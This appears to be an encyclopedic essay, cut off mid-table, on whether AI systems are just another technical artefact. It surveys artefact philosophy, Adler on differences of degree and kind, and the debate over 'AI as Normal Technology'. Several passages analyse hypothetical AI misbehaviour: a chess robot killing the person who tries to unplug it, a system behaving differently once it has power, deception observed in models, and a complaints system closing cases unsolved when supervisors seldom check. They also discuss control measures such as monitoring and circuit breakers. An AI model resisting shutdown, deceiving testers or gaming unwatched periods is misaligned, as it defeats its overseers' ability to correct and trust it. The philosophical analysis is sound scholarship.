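# Is AI just another technology? AI systems and the philosophy of technical artefacts

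## The claim, and what a technical artefact is

A technical artefact is an object that people make or adapt to serve a practical end, such as a hammer, a drug, a bridge or a computer program. Philosophers of technology ask what such objects are, where their functions come from, when two of them count as the same, and how they differ from stones, rivers and animals. For most of its history, the subject attracted little attention outside philosophy. Artificial intelligence (AI) has changed that, because some people base their defence of AI on the claim that an AI system is just another technical artefact, more capable than earlier ones but no different in nature.

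The philosopher Ashwin Jayanti (2024) reports the argument in order to question it. Defenders stress that AI systems are no different from earlier "unintelligent" technologies. They thereby imply that the economic, existential and ethical threats of AI either resemble those of any other technology or owe a great deal to exaggeration. Spelled out, the reasoning takes four steps:

1. AI systems are objects that people make for purposes.
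2. Each feature that supposedly sets AI systems apart already turns up, to a lesser degree, in earlier technologies.
3. So AI systems differ from earlier technologies only in degree.
4. So the threats they pose are of the usual kind, or people exaggerate them.

A critic might point out that AI systems act without anyone directing each step. A defender could reply that a thermostat does too, and that AI systems differ only in degree. If the defender can reply this way to every feature on the critic's list, step 3 seems to follow.

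Steps 1 to 3 concern what AI systems are, while step 4 concerns risk. A person could accept the first three steps and still fear AI, or reject step 3 and not be worried. For example, a dam ten times the size of any earlier dam differs from them only in degree, but the people living below it have good reason to worry about its size. An entirely new kind of musical instrument need not endanger anyone.

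Step 1 is the least contested. *An Agent or a Tool* (2025), a paper on AI and aesthetics, draws on Martin Heidegger's analysis of tools to show that one can plausibly think of AI as "a tool akin to a hammer". It also presents a rival view, that AI systems are agents, and notes that computer scientists already define them that way. The two views conflict less than they seem to, at least at this stage, because someone who calls an AI system an agent in the computer scientist's sense is not denying that people built it for a purpose.

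### What makes an object a technical artefact

The contrast with nature is the oldest part of the definition. In *Physics*, Aristotle separated animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) from the products of art. A natural thing has an internal source of motion and rest, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak. A bed or a coat, considered as a bed or a coat, has "no innate impulse to change", though its materials keep the tendencies they always had. A steel kettle falls when dropped because it is a lump of steel, not because it is a kettle. Crespo's *The Ontology of AI* applies Aristotle's categories to artefacts and counts AI among them.

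Modern philosophers have turned the contrast into a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* presents as standard. It has three conditions: someone must produce the object intentionally, modify some material in doing so, and do it for a purpose. Each condition is necessary, and the three together are supposed to be enough. Vaccari (2013), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, collects statements by Lynne Rudder Baker, Risto Hilpinen, Amie Thomasson and Randall Dipert that all tie artefacts to human intention, and describes this as a consensus in the field.

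An electric kettle easily meets the definition, because engineers designed it and workers built it so that other people could boil water. On most accounts software meets it too, even though it isn't a solid object. The encyclopedia's list of candidate artefacts also includes musical performances, languages and restaurants.

Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, launched a research programme from the Delft University of Technology on what kind of thing a technical artefact is. They started from the observation that people think about the world in two basic ways, as physical objects that act on each other as causes, and as agents, mostly human beings, who represent the world and act in it for reasons. Thinking about a technical artefact involves both. A kettle has a mass, a volume and a heating element of a certain electrical resistance, and it is also *for*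 boiling water.

Neither description can be derived from the other. A physicist who knew every measurement of the kettle, and nothing about people, could predict that water inside it would boil when current flowed, but not work out that the kettle is for boiling water rather than warming the worktop. Conversely, someone who knew only that the kettle boils water could not work out whether it is steel or glass. Kroes (2010), in *Engineering and the dual nature of technical artefacts*, found that engineers themselves describe artefacts in both ways, and concluded that technical artefacts are physical structures with functional properties.

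An artefact's function also sets a standard that the artefact can fail to meet. A kettle with a burnt-out element is broken, but a pebble that cannot boil water is not, because a pebble is not supposed to boil water. An object can malfunction only if it is supposed to do something, and what it is supposed to do depends on people in a way that its electrical resistance does not.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, connect the physical object with the people through what they call a use plan: a series of actions, usually worked out by a designer and passed on to users, in which someone handles an object to reach a goal. Putting water in the pot, filling the filter with grounds and so on, up to a fresh cup of coffee, is a use plan. It helps to separate an artefact's function from the other things it happens to do. A car carries people about, and it also pollutes and makes noise.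 Only the first figures in the plan that its designers devised and handed on. (Whether functions really come from the plans and intentions of people, or from a history in which some objects survived because of what they did, divides philosophers.)

Vaccari objects that the dual-nature account of Kroes, Meijers and their colleagues explains how people come to be justified in ascribing functions, but is presented as an account of what artefacts are. On this reading, an artefact's physical side only limits which functions people can sensibly ascribe to it. That leaves out how often technology departs from its makers' plans. Text messaging began as a side capability of mobile phones, and the QWERTY keyboard stayed in use even though, according to Vaccari, its inferior performance should have led people to abandon it. Vaccari questions how deep the duality goes, but accepts that the programme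 has taught philosophers something about design and use. The criticism also helps the defender of AI, since ordinary artefacts have surprised their makers too.

The definition has borderline cases. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tailor who cuts a coat and is left with scraps of cloth. The scraps result from intentional work, but the tailor did not intend to make them and they serve no purpose, so on the standard definition they are by-products rather than artefacts.

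A stone that someone picks up and uses as a hammer raises the opposite difficulty, because it has a purpose but no maker. Yet the user modifies the stone by using it. The first blow knocks off some fragments, and continued use wears it into a ball, so it is unclear at which blow it becomes an artefact. Dipert distinguishes three categories. He calls the unmodified stone an instrument and a stone that someone has shaped for hammering a tool. He keeps "artifact" for tools whose makers also intend other people to recognise them as tools, such as a claw hammer. The anthropologist Dan Sperber instead argues that the social sciences should drop "artefact" as a theoretical term, because intention, modification and function are all matters of degree.

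Houkes and Vermaas ran into a version of the problem themselves. If an artefact is whatever plays the right part in a use plan, then river water is an artefact when it cools a nuclear power station, which they acknowledge is odd. They therefore distinguish artefacts from everything else by human production, and then sort artefacts into kinds by their use plans.

These cases do little to weaken step 1. Sperber argues that there is no sharp line between artefacts and other things, but a claw hammer is far from wherever one might be drawn, and so is a chatbot, which does not occur in nature. The by-product case is more awkward for AI, because developers sometimes find abilities in a finished system that they did not intend it to have. To understand how that can happen, we need to know roughly how AI systems are made.

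### Models, weights and training

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's software refuses every loan applicant below a certain income, somebody typed that rule. In machine learning, the technique behind most of what is now called AI, people supply examples and a procedure that searches for a rule to fit them, instead of writing the rule themselves.

A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose an estate agent wants to estimate the price of a flat from its floor area, using the formula

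price = *w* × area

where *w* is a number that the agent does not yet know. Such an adjustable number is a *weight*. Start with a guess, *w* = 2, with prices in thousands of euros. A flat of 100 square metres that actually sold for 300 comes out at 200, which is 100 too low. To measure how bad that is, square the miss: 10,000.

Calculus gives the slope of the squared miss, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes, as 2 × (200 − 300) × 100 = −20,000. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger *w* would shrink the miss. The procedure therefore moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say one hundred-thousandth, which raises *w* from 2 to 2.2. The estimate becomes 220 and the squared miss falls to 6,400. A computer repeats this many times over thousands of flats, until the total miss stops shrinking. This automatic adjustment of weights to improve the score on a stated measure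 is called *training*.

Training produces a *model*, which consists of an architecture (the layout of the formula) and the weights that training settled on. The estate agent's model has one weight, while a large language model, the sort behind chatbots, has billions or more. Its architecture takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every fragment that might come next. In the first phase of training, the measure is how much probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next in an existing document. Developers then usually train the model further on other measures, such as people's ratings of its answers or whether its code passes a test.

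People choose the data, the architecture, the measure and when to stop training, but they do not choose the weights. An engineer can tell what the single weight in the case above means (2,200 euros per square metre), but when a model has billions of weights, any one of them seldom has a meaning that an engineer could read off. Because training favours whatever improves the measure, it can also give a model abilities that no one listed beforehand.

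A model on its own is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, runs it with other software and gives it inputs. Most products add standing written instructions about how the model should respond, and many connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a program that runs code. The model together with all this is an *AI system*. The same model can be part of a customer-service chatbot at one company and a programming assistant at another.

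Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, uses the dual-nature account to describe AI systems. Their structure includes the training sample (the data), the training engine (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the learned model, and the standards developers follow when combining them. Some of this structure is physical, such as the chips, and some is virtual, such as the data and algorithms. Including virtual parts stretches the account's original idea of structure, which was a physical body with a shape and a chemistry.

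On the functional side, Ratti separates a system's task from its goal. Sorting mortgage applications into two piles is a task that serves the goal of approving mortgages, which generally lies outside the machine-learning part, in what a bank does with the piles. There is hardly any gap between what a kettle produces and what people want from it. With a general-purpose language model the gap can be very wide, because the same task, producing text, serves goals as different as flirting and filing taxes. So the claim that "AI is a tool like any other" may be about a model or a system, and it may be easier to defend for one than for the other.

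### Differences in degree and differences in kind

Step 3 depends on the phrase "only in degree". The American philosopher Mortimer Adler gave the most careful treatment of it in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind. That debate has the same structure as the one about AI. One side lists things that only humans do, and the other finds a rudimentary version of each in some ape.

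Two things differ in degree when both have a certain property and one has more of it. Adler's later book *Intellect* gives the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, as vertebrates have a backbone and invertebrates have none. One such property is enough, and further ones only make us surer. In a 1966 lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler added the test that an intermediate is always possible between two things that differ in degree but impossible between two that differ in kind.

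The word "possible" matters there because intermediates can be missing without being impossible. Adler gives the example of a rainbow with some bands blacked out. The remaining colours look like separate kinds, but only because the shades between them are missing. On Adler's reading, Darwin thought species look separate for the same reason, because the intermediate varieties had died out. A pocket calculator and a chatbot also seem very different to anyone who ignores the decades of programs between them, so a wide gap is not by itself a difference in kind.

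Adler then divides real differences in kind into two sorts. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a conference paper on Adler's book, quotes his definition of a *superficial* difference in kind as one "based on and explained by an underlying difference in degree". The two things lie on opposite sides of a critical threshold on the same underlying scale. His example is ice, water and steam. Ice is rigid and water flows, but their molecules are the same and differ only in how they move. In another of the 1966 lectures, *Man and brute, part 1*, Adler finds this pattern among students of human fossils, who held that only humans speak in sentences and explained this by a brain that had passed some threshold of size and complexity.

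A *radical* difference in kind is one that no threshold on an underlying scale adequately explains. Examples are hard to find. A note in *The Objective Standard*, citing Adler's book, offers odd and even numbers, which differ in whether they divide evenly by two, with no underlying scale on which a number could move from one to the other. In *Intellect*, Adler declined to give an example from the physical world because he expected that someone would find a difference of degree beneath any he chose. His one serious candidate was human conceptual thought, such as the ability to understand what a triangle is when none is in sight, and he believed that no account of the brain could fully explain it.

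Economos reports that Adler still agreed to an empirical test. If a robot could converse in ordinary language as plausibly as a person, he would have to look for the mistake in his premises. She thought this a remarkable concession, because a success would in his own opinion prove him wrong, while a failure would leave the matter open.

Adler points out that two things can differ in both kind and degree, so a list of differences in degree, however long, does not show that they don't also differ in kind. A defender of AI who uses the thermostat reply, or one like it, therefore has to cover every relevant feature, while a critic needs only one that has no counterpart in earlier machines. The critic must also consider whether that difference in kind is superficial in Adler's sense. AI systems run on chips and do arithmetic, as spreadsheets do, so a fair first guess is that it is. But a superficial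 difference can still be important, as the difference between ice and water is to someone crossing a lake on foot.

The claim then depends on which features count as relevant. Economos saw that without some restriction, the idea of a radical difference would be empty, because every physical object would differ radically from every other just by occupying a different place. To show how easily things can differ in kind, she gives the example of a man with two arms and a man with one. A kettle's colour is not a relevant feature, since repainting a kettle does not make it a new kind of kettle. For technical artefacts, the serious candidates are the properties philosophers already use to say what an artefact is: where its function comes from, whether anyone designed it, what makes it the same artefact over time, and whether its goals are ever its own.

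## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most widely discussed defence of the view that AI is an ordinary technology. It barely discusses function, design or identity. Its title is meant as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Someone could accept one of these without the others, for example by agreeing that the AI of 2025 was a normal technology but expecting it to stop being one within ten years.

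Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. The journalist Derek Thompson, restating the argument, adds that new technologies normally produce financial bubbles and monopolies too, as the railways and Standard Oil did. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they think that staying in control requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. They reject the view, shared by AI's enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe, that AI resembles "a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people.

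### Slow effects and human control

A better AI method changes very little until people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the delay between invention and use. They distinguish between inventing methods, such as large language models, building products with them, a person or firm deciding to use those products, and that use spreading through society. The later stages depend on people changing their habits, workplaces and laws, which they do at their own pace however fast the methods improve.

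Electrification is the model case. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who switched to it gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, caution slows adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Problems like this are hard to spot in a complicated model. Narayanan and Kapoor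 surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Radiology offers some support from outside the essay. Prospect reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. One hospital is weak evidence, and it might have hired even more radiologists without the models. But it does show that a machine can get good at the central task of a job without eliminating the job.

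Narayanan and Kapoor begin their account of control by replacing intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with a person using AI, not with an unaided person. On that comparison, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent, except in a few activities where speed is decisive, such as chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

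Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The fear is that more capable systems will gain more power, and that this will end in loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and work on alignment, which means trying to ensure that a very powerful system would still act as people want. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from acquiring much power in the first place.

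Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can audit a system before releasing it and monitor it afterwards. It can install the equivalent of a circuit breaker, which halts the system when a measurement passes a limit. It can give the system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, and make important actions reversible. They expect that if a person had to approve every action, that person would start approving them without checking, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI, much as factory work came to consist largely of supervising machines.

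They argue that businesses have a reason to keep control of AI even when giving it up might seem cheaper, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores the traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this account, a system has to do well at unimportant decisions before it is trusted with important ones, so one that takes orders too literally will fail long before it can do serious harm.

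This assumes that a system's behaviour in small matters is a guide to its behaviour in large ones. A system that behaved well in testing but differently once it had power would violate that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI and by examining the system's internals. They also say that control becomes much easier if AI systems do not end up meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, and much of their argument depends on that condition.

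### The exchange over "normal"

The most detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came later in 2025 from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The reply disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. The forecasters call their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that would produce systems that can do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think AI cannot do.

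The AI Futures Project objects that the essay looks at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast it spreads. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, their doctors started typing cases into ChatGPT. One study the project cites found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this kind of argument, noting that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The forecasters reply that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The two sides are measuring different things, because the large number of users shows that AI is easy to take up, whereas the small number of hours shows that few people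 in 2024 had yet rearranged their work around it.

The forecasters think AI spread quickly because it is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that it fits into existing work with almost no effort. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. If that is right, the lesson of electrification may not apply to AI. Factory owners had to rebuild because the old layout did not suit electric power, whereas offices already suit an assistant that takes instructions in plain English. The dispute about the speed of adoption therefore depends in part on what sort of thing AI is.

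The AI Futures Project responds similarly to the essay's argument about speed limits. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, which the essay attributes to developers being unable to let cars learn by crashing. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, also without crashing much. The forecasters argue that the cars took so long because AI needed far more experience than a person does to learn the same thing, and they see no reason why that should stay true.

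Recursive self-improvement is a possible exception to the essay's argument that even unlimited progress in methods would still have to go through slow adoption. AI companies are themselves users of AI, with few regulations to satisfy and plenty of skill, so they can put a new method to use with little delay. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would not break the historical pattern, and that markets and regulation can handle safety. The essay itself argues that AI development already relies on AI, so automation will grow gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The forecasters agree that growth will be gradual, but add that a smooth curve can still rise very steeply. Gradual growth alone therefore does not guarantee that institutions will have time to adapt.

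They also defend the idea of superintelligence against the complaint that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The same is true of size, they say, if one insists on asking whether a long thin snake is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a man. This is a fair answer to the complaint, because it shows that a vague concept can be useful at the extremes, but it does not show that anyone can build a machine so much more intelligent than a human.

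Other critics focus on the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as arguing that AI's impacts are gradual, that AI is therefore continuous with past technologies, and that it is therefore normal. The post calls this a non sequitur. That would be correct if the argument were about what AI is, because gradual change can still produce a change in kind, as when slowly heated water turns to steam. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" mainly to describe how a technology affects society, and gradual impact is part of what they mean by it. The objection shows how easily a reader could mistake a conclusion about AI's effects for one about its nature.

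*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the label "normal". It discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to an AI oracle. The post argues that such a machine would have to think much as people do, and that calling it normal would be odd. But it need not be odd in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of the word, because however remarkable the oracle's inner workings, it would remain a tool as long as the executive kept the authority to ignore it.

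Normal technologies can also have unpredictable effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had social effects that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the harm that chatbots do by flattering vulnerable users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Allowing for such surprises makes the view more plausible, but also harder to refute. If normal technologies can be transformative, dangerous and surprising, then surprises from AI are no evidence against the view. Evidence against it would have to show that AI was gaining power that people had not given it, or that its effects were arriving much faster than institutions could respond.

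### What the essay says AI is

Only a small part of the essay describes AI as an object, mainly a passage on what Narayanan and Kapoor call a ladder of generality. Each step up the ladder reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning reduces it by using examples in place of hand-written rules, and a large language model makes it relatively trivial to build, say, a translation program. Effort can be greater or smaller, so the ladder is a good illustration of a difference in degree.

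This scale measures only programmer effort, though. Moving from the programming rung to the machine-learning rung also changes whether a person devised the rule that the machine follows, and the scale can't show whether that change matters.

Elsewhere they openly assume that AI resembles earlier technologies. Near the end they write that, despite obvious differences, AI and past technologies are "sufficiently similar" for established patterns to apply unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. That is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof when forecasting, but it is only a starting point for an account of what AI systems are. In an endnote, they also set aside whether someone using a particular AI system should think of it as a tool or as something like an intern or a tutor.

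Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations further complicate the word "tool". They oppose designs that leave safety decisions to the AI, or that give it wide access to data and resources so that it can judge better. They warn that such choices could help create the powerful, autonomous systems that people fear. Whether AI stays a tool therefore depends partly on what people decide to do with it, whereas a hammer stays a tool without any policy. They use "tool" to describe a role that people can keep AI in, and something could play that role without being like a hammer by nature.

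### The people inside the system

In an older argument about the nature of AI, Johnson and Verdicchio's *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) distinguishes a computational artefact, such as a program or a robot, from the larger whole that includes the artefact, the people who make it useful, and the institutions they work in. Johnson and Verdicchio call this whole an "AI system", a term that usually means only a model with its software, hardware and tools. Their other term, "sociotechnical system", avoids the confusion.

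What a technology is and does depends partly on the people around it. A new currency, however well programmed, is not money until a network of people accepts it as money. A military drone may select its own targets, but people decide to launch it and watch over it, and its strike counts as an act of war because of how governments understand such strikes. Johnson and Verdicchio think that AI looks like an independent actor only to someone who forgets these people, a mistake they call sociotechnical blindness.

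They also give an account of what engineers can mean by calling a machine "autonomous". A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without help, but its author fixed every step in advance, so it would be strange to call it autonomous. Another program buys shares in whichever company scores best on a list of criteria, so its purchases depend on data that arrive while it is running. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, and another picks one at random. The second version is more autonomous because it determines more of its course of action while running, based on conditions around it and without a person stepping in.

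Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler on a timer has hardly any. One that measures the moisture in the soil has more, and a wheeled robot that goes round the neighbourhood checking everyone's soil has even more. Johnson and Verdicchio contrast this with human autonomy, the ability to choose and act freely, which is why we hold people to moral rules. They argue that people who hear a machine called "autonomous" carry over the human meaning and imagine something with interests of its own.

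The same argument applies to unpredictability. The owners of the gardening robot can't say where it is at the moment, but only because they don't know what it has measured. Even if a machine makes a choice by detecting which way a particle of light goes, which no one can predict, its designers have limited what it can choose between. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its path but knows it will stay on the floor. When Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from the people who wrote to it, its tweets were surprising, but it did not learn to do anything besides tweet, such as use internet banking.

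Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They reply that the robot would need sensors to detect the person and some means of killing, and that a designer would have had to supply both. The robot's goal must also have come from a person or another machine, they argue, and any such chain of machines starts with a person.

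This argument supports the case that AI is an ordinary technology, because it explains away the feature that most seems to set AI apart. But it has become somewhat less convincing since 2017. A Roomba is tightly limited because its wheels and brushes can do so little. An AI system that can write and run programs on an internet-connected computer has a single tool that can do almost anything software can do, including internet banking. Johnson and Verdicchio can still hold the system's designers responsible, because the designers chose to provide that tool, but can no longer be as confident about what the system will not do.

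Machine learning raises a second difficulty. Johnson and Verdicchio insist that whenever a machine acts, a command for the action must be present in its software, put there "either directly by a programmer, or indirectly by means of machine learning". They concede a lot by including machine learning, because the people behind a trained model may have chosen the training procedure without choosing, or even imagining, the behaviour it produced. They discuss a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a child, and they answer that the designers should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. That is a fair answer for a robot dog, but it works only for harms that a designer could have thought of.

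The inference from the whole to the part is also weaker than it looks. An army is a sociotechnical system made up of weapons, people, rules and institutions, and a soldier's shot counts as an act of war because of what governments take it to mean, yet nobody concludes that soldiers have no autonomy. Because people surround AI at every stage, no AI system acts in isolation, and there is good reason to ask who launched it. But we can't infer from this what the computational part is like. Concluding that this part has no goals of its own requires a further reason, and here Johnson and Verdicchio rely on their account of how programs work.

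### Print, prices and large models

The other argument about what AI is compares it with institutions. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that treating large models as intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived". They group the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, which also let people use information that other people have gathered.

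The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices as summaries that compress an enormous amount of detail into something people can use. If frost destroys part of the coffee harvest in Brazil, the price of beans goes up, and a café owner in Lyon orders fewer. She does not need to know about the frost, shipping or the plans of other buyers. The summary is *lossy*, meaning that it leaves things out and nobody can work back from it to the original facts. Bureaucracies do something similar when they sort millions of different lives into a few categories on a form.

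On this account, a large language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of text. Training keeps the patterns in the text rather than the documents themselves. People can use the summary in ways they could never have used the documents, such as turning a plain argument into flowery prose or the reverse. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, that person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

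Using a chatbot can seem like talking to somebody. Proponents of the ordinary-technology view point out that people have always used invented characters, from the trickster Anansi to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information without believing that the characters exist. People also speak of markets and states as if they wanted things. On this view, a chatbot's manner would be another such device.

The comparison also explains some of AI's failings. A summary does harm through what it leaves out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Large models, likewise, tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Farrell and colleagues argue that the models tend to state falsehoods fluently because they have no conception of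 truth and falsity.

Although Farrell and colleagues share Narayanan and Kapoor's dislike of talk about superintelligence, they compare AI to print and markets rather than to steam and electricity. They expect the effects of large models to be "markedly different" from those of steam and electricity, which had large effects on culture but are not means of passing on what people know. Someone who compares AI to electricity will watch productivity and the layout of workplaces, while someone who compares it to print will worry about misinformation, whether culture becomes more uniform, and who profits from other people's writing. The remedies differ too. People worked for a long time to establish editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for markets.

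They also separate what a technology is from how much it matters. Wikipedia, they note, was a new cultural technology that may have had limited effects. Their claim about what large models are could therefore be correct whether the models turn out to be as important as print or much less so.

The claim best fits the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. It also fits training on human workers' ratings fairly well, since those are another kind of human judgement. But developers can also train a model on whether its code passes a test, and then some of what it learns comes from the test. The extreme case is the chess program AlphaZero, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor mention, became better than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than a description of the game. It is hard to see whose knowledge AlphaZero was summarising,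 and the comparison with a library becomes weaker as a model learns more in this way.

A model is also only one part of an AI system. A system that combines a language model with a browser and a credit card could book a flight, which a library catalogue never does. Farrell and colleagues think intelligent agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it and revise them, and set themselves new goals. Tools give the system some ability to perceive and act, but they do not obviously enable it to set itself new goals.

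They allow that some future AI might do everything on the list, since human brains do and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not. But they deny that large models will get there by becoming larger. Farrell and Shalizi repeat this in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The argument therefore covers only large models, which makes it easier to defend but less useful to anyone who wants to say that AI in general is ordinary.

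Grouping large models with markets and languages is also odd. A hammer easily meets the standard definition of an artefact, but markets and languages fit it much less well, since they grew out of the dealings of countless people, most of whom were not trying to create a market or a language. If a large model is more like a market than a hammer, it may well not be an agent, but it is not a typical technical artefact either.

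## The case that AI systems are a new kind of artefact

Some philosophers agree that people make AI systems for purposes, but think these systems have a property that earlier artefacts lacked. They disagree about which property. A convincing candidate has to be absent from all earlier machines and present either in AI systems generally or in a clearly defined class of them.

### Misalignment and unintended consequences

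Jayanti distinguishes two ways in which a technology can depart from its designer's intentions. With an ordinary artefact, unintended consequences involve a gap between the designer's intentions and the context in which people use it. AI systems can have such consequences too, but a gap can also open between the designer's intentions and the technical function itself. Jayanti connects this second gap with the problem of alignment and regards it as unique to AI. On this view, people who answer concerns about AI's unintended behaviour by saying that every technology does things its makers never intended are conflating the two gaps.

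When burglars listen in on a baby monitor, they use it in a way the company that sells it did not intend. The monitor still works as designed, and the trouble comes from who is using it and where. Suppose instead that a company trains a system to deal with customers' complaints, and the system learns to close complaints without solving them. It would do the wrong thing in any office that used it, because it learned a different job from the one the company intended.

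A car that pollutes falls on the ordinary side of Jayanti's line, as it should, but "context of use" doesn't fully explain why. A car emits exhaust wherever it is driven. The context affects how much harm the exhaust does, since one car in a desert doesn't produce smog the way a million cars in a city do. The car is ordinary because polluting doesn't change the car's function, which is to carry people, as its designers intended.

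Drugs are harder to classify. A hay fever tablet that makes people drowsy is like the car, because it relieves the sneezing and the drowsiness is a side effect. But companies have also chosen heart drugs because they suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors believed led to deaths, and patients who took them died more often than patients who didn't. These drugs did well on the measure used to choose them but failed at what everyone wanted from them, in the patients they were meant for. That is very close to the gap that is supposed to be unique to AI.

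A recommender system, such as software that chooses the next video on a website, should fall on the AI side. Suppose its engineers want people to see videos they will be glad to have watched, but train the system to maximise clicks because clicks are easy to count. It learns to favour videos that make people angry. In Ratti's terms, it performs its task and misses its goal. If its function is to maximise clicks, it performs it well, and the engineers made an ordinary mistake about what to measure. If its function is to show people what they will value, it fails, and Jayanti's gap appears. If the company wanted clicks all along because it sells advertising, the anger is a side effect, like a car's exhaust. The same software can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on what we take its function to be, and theories of function disagree about that.

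*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) offers a different explanation of such cases. Many artefacts are composites, in which something complete in itself serves as material for a larger whole, and advanced AI systems have many such layers. People can impose different ends at different levels, and those ends can conflict. With the recommender, the engineers may want accurate predictions of clicks, the product team satisfied viewers, and the directors revenue. An apparent gap between the designer's intentions and the function may then be a conflict between the intentions of different groups of designers.

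A remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which Jayanti quotes in a note, also makes the line look less sharp. Wiener thought that people's inadequate view of their own purposes had done relatively little harm in the past only because their technical means were so limited. The computer scientist Stuart Russell repeats the remark in *Human Compatible* (2019). If Wiener was right, the gap between what people want and what they build into their machines is old, and more capable machines have made it matter more, which would be a difference in degree.

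Jayanti's distinction still captures a way in which trained systems differ from the heart drug. The drug has one effect that its makers misjudged, whereas a trained system can acquire a whole pattern of behaviour that nobody thought of and carry it out competently. The complaints system, for example, might learn to close difficult cases on Friday afternoons, when supervisors seldom check. But this ability has more to do with how training produces behaviour than with where the gap lies, and AI programs with hand-written rules lack it.

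### A history of tools, with a break at neural networks

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, looks for the difference between AI and other technologies in how they come between a person and the world. He begins with an example from the philosopher of technology Don Ihde. A dentist who runs a steel probe over a tooth feels the tooth, not the metal against her palm. In the same way, a blind man's stick stops being an object for him, and he feels the pavement at its tip. Vacura arranges technologies in six stages, each further than the last from this kind of direct extension of the body.

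| Stage | What the technology does | Examples |
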